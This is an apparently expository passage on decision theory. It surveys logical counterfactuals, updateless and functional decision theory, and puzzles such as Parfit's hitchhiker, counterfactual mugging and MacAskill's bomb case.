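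Independently built twins are a problem for Taylor's proposal, as they were for Kocurek's. If one team had written B, the other would presumably still have written A, so the first team's robot defects. The robot could reason that whatever led one team to write B would probably have led the other to write it too, but it would then be treating its own program as evidence about the other team, as an evidential agent does.

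The essay *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* handles such twins by changing both programs at once. Its agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for other processes that match its own decision process once it relabels their inputs and outputs. For each likely match, it supposes that it responds differently to its inputs and that the other process responds in the corresponding way. If it is 80% confident in the match, it assigns the other 20% to the possibility that the other process does not vary with its choice, as CDT assumes. It departs from CDT's recommendation only if it expects to gain by doing so.

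To find matches, the essay recommends the methods programmers already use to check whether two programs do the same thing, such as comparing their code or feeding both varied inputs and looking for a case where they differ. If a predictor claims a good record, randomised trials can show whether she is tracking decisions or only a gene correlated with them. No test would show a gene changing with the agent's decision, so the agent two-boxes against a predictor who reads genes.

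The essay's agent also doesn't draw every conclusion from its suppositions, so it never reaches a contradiction. The essay admits that this agent would fail against a predictor who rewarded it for choosing its second-best option. A broader limitation is that the agent still has to know which processes to change along with its own. Replacing a function everywhere it appears gives a consistent world, but FDT's critics were asking how to decide where it appears.

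### Choosing the other program

Many programs would have taken Y. If A takes the $5, the alternatives include a program that always takes $10, one that compares the two amounts, and one that takes whichever bill is on the left. Taylor accepts that the proposal doesn't determine which of these the robot would have been running. In most problems this doesn't matter, because the robot would have received the same amount (here, $10) whichever one it ran. It would matter if the payoff depended on how the robot decides instead of on what it does.

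One repair is to suppose the smallest possible change to the program, so that the robot runs A′, which is identical to A except that it returns Y in this situation. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* applies this idea to the five-and-ten problem. The agent constructs two edited versions of itself, one that takes the $5 in this situation and one that takes the $10, and searches for proofs of what each would receive. It finds that the first gets $5 and the second gets $10, so it takes the $10. Löb's theorem causes no trouble because the proofs are about simple programs with the choice already written in, not about the outcome of the agent's own search.

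This method does worse when other agents can read the agent's code. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that cooperates only if its own cooperation makes the agent cooperate. The agent considers one edited program that always cooperates and one that always defects. Neither responds to the opponent, so the opponent defects against both. With the payoffs from the twin prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating earns nothing and always defecting earns $1,000, so the agent defects. A program that cooperated because the opponent did could have earned $1,000,000, but the agent never considers it. The post accepts this drawback because the method is designed to ignore any difference between making a choice and having been committed to it in advance.

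A commenter on the post says that the method is basically CDT, because writing a choice into the agent's program resembles setting the act in one of Pearl's graphs. Whether this is right seems to depend on how one describes the environment, which the post treats as a function of the agent's program. Suppose a predictor simulates the agent. If the description has the predictor run whatever program the agent has, the edit affects both the simulation and the choice at the real boxes, and the agent one-boxes. If the description contains a separate copy of the original program, the edit doesn't change that copy, and the agent two-boxes as FDT′ does.

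Small edits can also produce foolish programs. An edit might add a special case to a robot's code that makes it cross a bridge for no reason. If a troll blows up the bridge under anyone who crosses for a bad reason, the robot would think that crossing is fatal, even if a sensible program could cross safely. Taylor concedes that an agent that chooses the alternative program this way could do badly on problems like Troll Bridge.

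### Demski's repeated choice

If the change is larger, the supposed world may be very unlike the actual one. Demski imagines an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left, which always yields 10, and going right, which always yields 5. The agent has learned to go left. To consider going right, it has to imagine a universe in which its program goes right despite what it has learned. Such a program might fit best in a universe where this repeated choice almost never occurs and going right usually yields a lot. For example, if going right yielded 100 in a tenth of the universes it imagines and 5 in the rest, the agent would value going right at 14.5 and do so.

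Demski then describes how this could keep happening, using a series of programs with built-in exceptions. The *N*th program goes right if at least *N* turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/*N* of them. Suppose the worlds that produce such programs vary a great deal, and about 10% of them are far better than the actual world. By the time *N* reaches about 10, the agent will probably have come across a program from one of these excellent worlds. Whenever the agent has gone left on 90% of its turns, that program's exception applies. Going right then seems to indicate that the agent is in the excellent world, so it goes right. It could never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time, and would average about 9.5 a turn instead of 10. Demski admits that this account is loose, since Taylor has not specified a full decision procedure.

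Taylor replies that any account of the supposition has to imagine something strange here. If an agent that tries to maximise a certain utility function goes right on the tenth turn, there are three possible explanations:

- Going right maximises that utility function after all.
- The agent is really maximising a different utility function.
- The agent doesn't maximise anything.

FDT supposes that the agent's fixed procedure for maximising utility returns "right". Taylor considers this the strangest of the three suppositions. It is much easier to imagine that the agent has other goals or is not a perfect maximiser. An agent that intends to go right on its hundredth turn should therefore expect to find that its code is not a pure maximiser's.

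Demski found the proposal more plausible after this reply but still expected it to fail in the repeated choice. That seems right. Taylor's supposition is more natural than FDT's, but it lets the reward for going right change along with the program, a mistake similar to that of the evidential agent that worried about cosmic rays. To make a good decision, the agent needs to count that reward as 5, as it does under FDT's supposition.

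Taylor acknowledges that the approach is similar to EDT, since both treat the kind of agent one is as dependent on one's policy. Unusual choices are evidence that an unusual process produced the agent, much as smoking is evidence of the lesion. If the agent supposes that a smoker's program would probably have come with the lesion, it will not smoke. To smoke, it has to suppose that its program is different while holding fixed whether it has the lesion, and Taylor has not worked out how the agent should decide whether to hold that fixed.

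Demski also asks how the agent would know which programs produce which policies. It can't start out with accurate beliefs about this, because working out what a program does takes reasoning. Taylor answers that the agent should learn mathematical facts as it goes along but evaluate its policy as if it had not yet observed anything. Demski is uneasy about treating mathematical and empirical uncertainty so differently.

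Taylor later moved back towards counterfactual nonrealism after modelling the choice between $5 and $10 in linear logic, in which using an assumption can use it up. For example, a dollar that buys a candy bar cannot also buy a gumball. Similarly, the agent can draw up a plan for taking each bill but can carry out only one, and it finds out what its program returns only by acting. Taylor had also come to worry more that policy-dependent source code requires a collection of deterministic universes rather than one, but still wasn't confident in either view.

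### Schwarz's dilemma about beliefs and desires

The choice between a small edit and a different program also arises for people. In the 2019 blog post *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz, who is otherwise happy with CDT, describes a problem about what would have motivated a different act. Suppose you have every reason to choose B, and will choose it. If you had chosen A, would your beliefs and desires have been different, or would you have acted against the ones you have?

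Suppose first that if you had acted otherwise, your beliefs and desires would have been different. If you are afraid of heights, you sensibly stay away from the edge of a cliff. If you had gone there, you presumably wouldn't have been afraid. You may well think it better to stand at the edge unafraid than to stay away afraid, so under the theory you should go. This is bad advice, because you can't choose to lose your fear.

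Schwarz's other example is Professor Procrastinate, who declines to write a review because he knows he would never finish it. If he had accepted for good reasons, he would perhaps have been more conscientious and finished. The theory then wrongly implies that he should accept. Schwarz adds that if people's beliefs and desires always changed to fit their acts, they would maximise expected utility whatever they did, but people can surely choose irrationally.

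If your beliefs and desires had instead stayed the same, you would be walking towards the cliff because of a glitch in your brain, despite having every reason not to. You would probably turn round at once, feel disturbed and see a doctor. Someone deciding whether to visit the edge doesn't want to know how such a glitch would turn out. Giving some probability to each possibility only combines their problems.

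The robot faces the same dilemma. If it supposes that it was running a very different program, that program may have had different goals. If it supposes that only one step of A was edited, the rest of A still runs after that step and may turn the robot around.

Gallow replies to Schwarz with a puzzle from Ned Hall. If Bob pays little attention to clothes, it seems true that he wouldn't have noticed if I had worn a pink shirt today. But he would have noticed if a small miracle had turned my shirt pink in front of him. When we judge the conditional, we take it for granted that shirts don't suddenly change colour, and imagine that I put on a pink one this morning. Gallow calls such assumptions subjunctive presuppositions. In the cliff example, we could presuppose that your beliefs and desires don't change while you choose, and that you have a reason for going that keeps motivating you until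 you arrive. You would then be frightened at the edge but would not turn round.

Schwarz objects that some presuppositions that make sense in conversation are illegitimate in decision theory. The presupposition about the shirt changes what happened this morning, and a causal theorist can't allow changes to the past whenever they are convenient. Gallow agrees that decision theory needs a further account of which presuppositions to make. Schwarz also asks what someone with no reason to go to the cliff would say if a passer-by asked her why she was going. We can stipulate that she keeps walking, but we still have to imagine what she thinks she is doing. Similarly, a designer could make the robot's edit last until the robot has finished the act, but would have to decide how the rest of the program represents the act.

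### Learning which world is actual

Some people avoid these questions by denying that an agent changes anything when it chooses. On this view, "I am a one-boxer" and "I am a two-boxer" describe two possible worlds, and the agent learns which one it lives in by working through Newcomb's problem. We can list the possible worlds and see that one-boxers are richer, without asking what a two-boxer would have got by taking one box.

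Critics ask how to choose the worlds on the list. Suppose a payment depends on the thousandth digit of pi. Someone who has calculated the digit knows that a world where it is different is impossible. A less capable version of her could include both worlds, but might not be able to analyse the rest of the problem.

Another difficulty involves two players who each choose whether to pay 1. If the first pays, the second receives 10, and if the second pays, the first receives 9. If each tries to list the possible worlds by simulating the other, neither will ever finish. A defender of the view answers that nobody has to simulate anything. There are four possible outcomes:

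| | Second player pays | Second player doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| First player pays | 8 for the first, 9 for the second | −1 for the first, 10 for the second |
| First player doesn't pay | 9 for the first, −1 for the second | 0 each |

As we learn more about the players, we can judge which outcome is likely. This is enough for someone watching the game, but a player who is still deciding also needs to know whether the other player is more likely to pay if she pays too, and she can't learn that from the list. The defender accepts this and says the view was never meant as a way of making decisions.

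Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) agrees that an agent implements a decision more than it makes one, but tries to keep a way to compare acts. Leong distinguishes "raw counterfactuals", which are consistent descriptions of how things could have been, from the "decision counterfactuals" of CDT. If you defect in a prisoner's dilemma, the causal theorist imagines that you were the kind of person who defects until the moment of choice, when you magically cooperated. Leong regards this as a useful shortcut because it avoids working out a whole alternative past. It fails in Newcomb's problem because the predictor responded to the kind of person you were.

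Leong also wants to give FDT a consistent foundation. In this approach, we find a function *f*′ that is similar to the agent's function *f* but returns the output we want to consider, and put *f*′ in place of *f* in every process linked to the agent's decision. We then don't have to suppose that *f* returns something it doesn't. Leong has not yet said how similar *f*′ must be, or in what respects, so this leaves the same gap as Taylor's choice of B.

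If an agent knows too much, only one raw counterfactual may fit what it knows. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor has put in the $1,000,000 if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. An agent that sees the million can infer that it will take only one box. Leong proposes erasing what the agent knows about its decision, and therefore also its knowledge that the box is full. Two consistent possibilities remain. A one-boxer sees the million and takes it, while a two-boxer sees an empty box and gets $1,000, so one-boxing is better.

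This still requires there to be a fact about what a two-boxer would do on seeing the million, even though a perfect predictor would never let a two-boxer see it. Leong therefore has the predictor check how the agent's program responds to an input that represents a full box. A program can respond to such an input even if it could never be in the situation the input describes.

The same method works for the choice between $5 and $10. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability *p*, and then sees that *p* should be zero. It doesn't need to remember that it maximises utility.

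In other problems, the agent can't safely forget how it makes decisions. Suppose that after one-boxing, the agent will choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after two-boxing, it will choose between nothing and $10 million. If it forgets how it decides, it no longer knows that it would take the larger amount. One-boxing could then leave it with $1,001,000 or $1,002,000, and two-boxing with $1,000 or $10,001,000, so neither act has a definite value. Leong solves this by evaluating policies that each cover all three decisions. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

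## Should the supposition be about a whole policy?

Leong evaluates several decisions together because the value of each depends on the others. Some theorists think an agent should always choose this way. The agent supposes a policy that covers every situation it might have been in, rather than a single act in its actual situation. It judges each policy as if it had not yet observed anything, then takes the act that the best policy assigns to what it has observed.

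In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) discusses a story by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Accepting any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, so both CDT and EDT recommend accepting it. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she had bound herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

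Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne think the story shows only that Eve lacks a useful ability, the ability to bind herself. Meacham replies that if Eve could bind herself, she would face a different problem, and that a theory which does well in that problem is still at fault if following it leads her to disaster in the original one. Some theories avoid the disaster without binding. Under Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", for example, an agent does what it would have bound itself to do at the outset.

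David Gauthier had earlier argued that it can be rational to carry out a plan because it was worth adopting, even if the agent no longer benefits from carrying it out. Gauthier's agent must have adopted the plan, whereas Meacham's needs no plan, willpower or foresight and only has to work out which policy would have been best. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) had proposed a similar rule for artificial agents. The rule became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

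### Choosing before updating

An agent that has observed *x* normally updates its probabilities on *x* and then compares acts:

EU(*a*, given *x*) = Σ P(*o* given *x*, on the supposition of *a*) × U(*o*)

An agent that chooses a policy π instead keeps the probabilities it had before observing anything:

EU(π) = Σ P(*o* on the supposition of π) × U(*o*)

It finds the policy π* with the highest value and performs π*(*x*), the act that π* assigns to *x*. McAllister (2011) points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that an agent that remembers π* never has to calculate another expected utility.

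This agent still uses evidence, because its policy can assign different acts to different observations. In one of Dai's examples, an agent watches balls being drawn from an urn that holds five red and five white, and scores points for accurate predictions. The best policy is to assign red a probability equal to the share of red balls left. If the first ball is red, for instance, the agent gives the next one a 4/9 chance of being red, as it would if it had updated.

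The two methods agree whenever what the agent would do on observing *x* affects neither how likely *x* is nor what happens if the agent observes something else. The value of a policy is then a sum with a separate term for each observation, so the agent can maximise the terms one at a time. Predictors break this separation because they respond to what the agent would do in situations that may never arise.

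Dai's first version of UDT still considered one output at a time. In 2010 Dai noticed that this can fail when two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, must each pick A or B and win $10 each if they pick differently. An agent that considers only its response to "1" can't coordinate it with its response to "2", so both copies may pick A. An agent that considers whole policies can choose "A if I am 1, B if I am 2". Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, although the choice of version makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

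### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. For her, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once she reaches the city, paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. If she knows in the desert that she will do this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. Judged in advance, the policies have these values:

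EU(pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

EU(refuse) = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

So an agent that chooses a policy pays.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Leong also discusses, the predictor fills the second box if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. If she is right 99% of the time, the four possible policies have these values:

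| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 only if the million is there. But an agent that updates on seeing the million compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. Its choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

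Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is inconsistent, and the payoffs support them. If we add $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's payoffs, they match those for the boxes: paying is worth $1,000,000, the same as leaving the thousand; refusing after a rescue is worth $1,001,000, the same as taking both boxes when the million is there; and dying is worth $1,000, the same as taking both when it isn't. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the driver's case seems different because it involves betraying someone who saved your life. But that difference may be a good reason to pay, since someone who cares about keeping promises has a motive that the payoffs leave out.

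They also argue from the value of information. An evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box was full, if the predictor took the blindfold into account. It seems odd for a rational agent to pay to avoid free and accurate information. An agent that chooses its policy in advance doesn't need the blindfold, because it can adopt a policy that gives the same response whatever it sees.

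### Counterfactual mugging

In both of those problems, an agent that follows the best policy usually becomes rich. Vladimir Nesov devised a harder case, counterfactual mugging, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to March 2009. In Dai's version, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 had it landed heads. The coin has landed heads, and she now asks the agent for the $100.

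With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is still the better policy with a much less reliable predictor, as long as it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

An agent that updates on heads knows that it will not receive the $10,000, so both CDT and EDT recommend refusing. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents following either theory would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the updateless agent as giving the heads world and the tails world equal weight even after it learns which one it is in.

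The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is the kind of person who pays. An agent that pays the mugger gets nothing in return, and would have benefited only if the coin had landed differently. Anyone who pays the driver out of gratitude therefore has no similar reason to pay the mugger.

### Causal and evidential policies

Supposing a policy doesn't avoid the dispute between causal and evidential supposition. Meacham's formula for the value of a policy contains a blank like the one in the formula for acts:

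CoEU(π) = Σ P₀(*w* on the supposition of π) × U₀(*w*)

The sum runs over possible worlds *w*, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. An evidential planner fills the blank by conditioning on the fact that it has policy π. A causal planner fills it by imaging on π, which holds fixed whatever the policy can't influence.

The two planners often agree, even where CDT and EDT disagree about acts. One example, which Meacham borrows from Arntzenius, is a series of baseball bets. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet.

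If the agent hears that it will win its bet, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1. If the agent hears that it will lose, EDT still recommends the Red Sox, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. So the evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents per game on average. A causal agent ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents per game on average. An evidential planner would also choose the Yankees, because before any announcement a policy of betting on them is plainly better.

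Causal and evidential planners disagree when the prediction is made before they plan. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor who relies on the agent's genes. If the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth in the ordinary, opaque version of Newcomb's problem, a causal planner who starts planning after that still takes both boxes. An evidential planner takes only one, because having a one-boxing policy is evidence of one-boxing DNA.

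In the table below, the causal planner plans before any prediction except in the case about DNA.

| | CDT | EDT | Causal planner | Evidential planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | Both | Both | One | One |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
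| Baseball bets | Yankees | Red Sox | Yankees | Yankees |
| Opaque box, DNA read at birth | Both | One | Both | One |

The causal planner could instead imagine planning before her birth. Cooper and colleagues note that she might then treat her policy as fixing her genes, and take one box. But she wouldn't exist yet to do the planning, and the supposition that she chooses her own genes isn't obviously a causal one.

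Evidential planning corrects EDT in XOR blackmail and the baseball bets, where EDT goes wrong by updating on a letter or an announcement. It doesn't help with the smoking lesion if the lesion influences which policies people adopt, because a policy of smoking is then evidence of the lesion even before any updating. Dai's agent plans neither causally nor evidentially, but it still has to suppose, as an FDT agent does, that its algorithm has a different output.

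### Bomb

MacAskill's main example against FDT, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, applies to policy choice generally. In it, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box if she predicted you would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in it. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

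The original wording leaves open whether she predicted what you would do on seeing a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* states explicitly that she did, which makes it easy to compare the policies. Let *B* be the amount you would pay to avoid burning to death. The two policies for the case where you see a bomb then have these expected costs:

- Take the right box: about $100, since the bomb is almost certainly there.
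- Take the left box: *B* × 10⁻²⁴, since the box is almost certainly empty.

Taking the left box is the better policy unless *B* is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If *B* is $10 trillion, for example, the policy's expected cost is a hundred-billionth of a dollar. So an agent that chooses by policy takes the left box even after seeing the bomb, and burns. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100 instead.

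MacAskill thinks this recommendation violates a principle that any decision theory should respect: an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act will yield should choose the act that yields the most. Paying the driver and leaving $1,000 in a transparent box also violate this principle, so a defender of policy choice has already rejected it without considering the bomb case. But someone who rejected it because paying the driver seemed sensible may want to reconsider when following the policy would kill her.

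### Making the bad situation unlikely

Soares gives a general reply in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, a written exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He holds that the purpose of a decision procedure is to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely. When someone describes a bad situation and asks what the agent would do in it, a good procedure may respond in a way that makes the description inconsistent.

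He illustrates this with XOR blackmail, the case of the termite letter. A homeowner who would refuse to pay gets the letter exactly when she has termites, and one who would pay gets it exactly when she doesn't. Her policy affects when the letter arrives, but not whether she has termites. Soares thinks that even with the letter in her hand, she should compare the two policies across both cases, with and without termites, rather than update on having received it, and so refuse to pay. The predictor had to consider how she would respond to a letter if she had no termites, and no letter arrives in that case because she would refuse.

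In the bomb case, the reply is that people who would take the left box almost never see a bomb in it. If a trillion trillion of them faced the problem, about one would burn and the rest would save $100 each. If the predictor were perfect, nobody with this policy would see a bomb. One way of putting this is that the agent dies to benefit its other versions. The *Reframing* essay objects that we have no reason to think those versions exist.

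The reply explains why the policy is good, but MacAskill asks what to do when the bomb is there. The predictor can err, so the situation is possible, and the person in it has strong evidence that she is the rare exception.

### Good dispositions and rational acts

Causal theorists can say that the disposition to take the left box is useful but the act is irrational, as many of them say about one-boxing. Schwarz makes this point about someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. A person known to refuse would probably not have been blackmailed, but "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The only options left are to pay $1 or be ruined.

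Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their agents end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents are compared. Among people being blackmailed, those who pay do better, and among people who see a bomb, those who take the right box do better. Refusers do better only if we also count how seldom they are blackmailed. Schwarz thinks an engineer building an agent should count this, but that the engineer could get the same benefit from a causal agent with a different utility function. A causal agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would refuse to pay, and blackmailers would leave it alone.

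MacAskill makes a related distinction between the things a theory can evaluate, such as acts, dispositions and decision procedures. For example, the philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism judges sets of rules by their results and acts by whether they follow the best rules, so a right act need not have the best results. Choosing by policy similarly judges policies by their results and acts by whether they follow the best policy. Its defenders need a reason to judge an act this way when the agent could do better by departing from the policy.

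One reason for doubt is that an agent can't choose its whole policy at the moment it acts. Schwarz develops this in the blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021) using a case from Arif Ahmed. In a Newcomb problem where the clear box is empty, the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Together, the two choices have these payoffs:

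| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A causal agent that decides one thing at a time will bet that the predictor was right, since she nearly always is. Knowing this, it can one-box and expect $125. But a causal agent that chose both steps at once after the prediction would reject this plan, because taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong pays $50 more in each column. Schwarz's explanation is that the agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like those of another person. Planning causally also doesn't always pay better than acting causally. Here, both undominated plans involve betting against a predictor who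 is almost never wrong, and neither is likely to yield as much as $125.

Meacham mentions a case that supports Schwarz's view of future acts. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at a bar but will probably start drinking if she goes. The best policy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. It evaluates each policy on the supposition that she will follow it, even though she has good reason to think she won't follow this one. This is the same mistake as telling Professor Procrastinate to accept a review he will never write.

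Bermúdez (2010) argues that sticking to an earlier plan seems compelling only from a perspective that can't guide action. The person at the boxes has to act from her own perspective, from which she can see the bomb.

The *Reframing* essay tries to keep the recommendations without calling them rational. It describes them as following from a general commitment to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would then identify which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would cover how to make one's future self choose irrationally. This seems a fair description of someone who made the commitment before the predictor examined her. But it gives no reason to take the left box to someone who first hears of the idea while looking at the bomb. UDT and Meacham's theory give her the same advice whether or not she has ever made a commitment.

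### Which earlier standpoint?

"Before any observation" could refer to several standpoints. Meacham first considers using the agent's earliest actual probabilities, but finds it arbitrary to privilege them. Strangely, if an agent came into existence already knowing what was in Newcomb's boxes, its earliest probabilities would include that knowledge, and even an evidential planner would take both boxes.

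Meacham prefers "ur-priors", the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all. Using them stops choices from depending on what the agent happened to know first, but makes every choice depend on probabilities that nobody has ever held. Philosophers also disagree about whether there is a single correct set of ur-priors. In counterfactual mugging, an agent whose ur-prior gave heads a probability above about 99% would refuse to pay, while an agent whose ur-prior gave heads a lower probability would pay.

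A very early standpoint can also bring in events before the agent's birth. In a case from Schwarz, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to none, so FDT recommends that he have children, even though he already exists and having them will only make him miserable.

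Mathematical uncertainty makes the choice of standpoint harder. Suppose the mugger uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the $100 because the digit is odd. Before doing any calculation, an agent might give "even" a probability of one half, which makes the expected value of a policy of paying $4,950, whereas an agent that knows all of mathematics gives "even" a probability of zero and values the policy at −$100. The planner can't be ignorant of all mathematics, because it has to calculate what its policies lead to, so someone must decide which mathematical facts it knows.

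Dai left this open, assuming that a "mathematical intuition" supplies the agent's probabilities. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Updateless decision theory*, much of the research on UDT concerns this kind of uncertainty, which nobody has yet properly formalised. One could have the agent update on mathematics but not on observations, so that it pays when the mugger tosses a coin and refuses when she uses pi. But if determinism is true, how the coin lands also follows from the laws and the initial state of the universe. An agent whose prior included those facts, and that could calculate from them, would refuse in both cases.

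### One agent or several?

The essay *You're Not One “You”* argues that the two sides misunderstand each other because they treat the person before the coin toss and the person after it as one agent. It compares two versions of counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes, in which tails costs $1 and heads pays $2. In the first version, one person faces both outcomes. In the second, Alice accepts the offer, Bob receives the $2 on heads, and Clare is asked for the $1 on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves.

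Alice wants Clare to pay, because the offer is worth 50 cents on average to the people she cares about. The coin lands tails, and Clare refuses. Nobody would call Clare irrational, and the essay suggests that we should view one person's earlier and later selves in the same way. The earlier self can reasonably try to bind the later one, and the later self can reasonably refuse if nothing binds it. Anyone who says that people who pay "do better" is judging the later self by the earlier self's standard, which is the point in dispute. The essay accepts that an evidential theorist who judges everyone by the later self's standard also assumes the point in dispute.

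This is right about the circularity, but different aims don't fully explain the disagreement, because Alice and Clare can want the same things and still disagree about whether Clare should update. Suppose Clare shares Alice's concern for Bob. After tails, she knows that Bob will receive nothing whatever she does, so paying still costs her $1 and helps nobody. She will pay only if she also keeps evaluating the offer with the probabilities Alice had before the toss.

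A commenter on the essay mentions the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if she predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. With a perfect predictor, someone who always pays gains $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. The earlier self and both later selves would therefore rather be someone who pays. Yet after heads, the $10,000 depends on what the agent would have done after tails, so a causal agent keeps its $100, just as it defects against its twin. An evidential agent can pay even after updating, provided that it takes paying on heads as evidence that it would have paid on tails.
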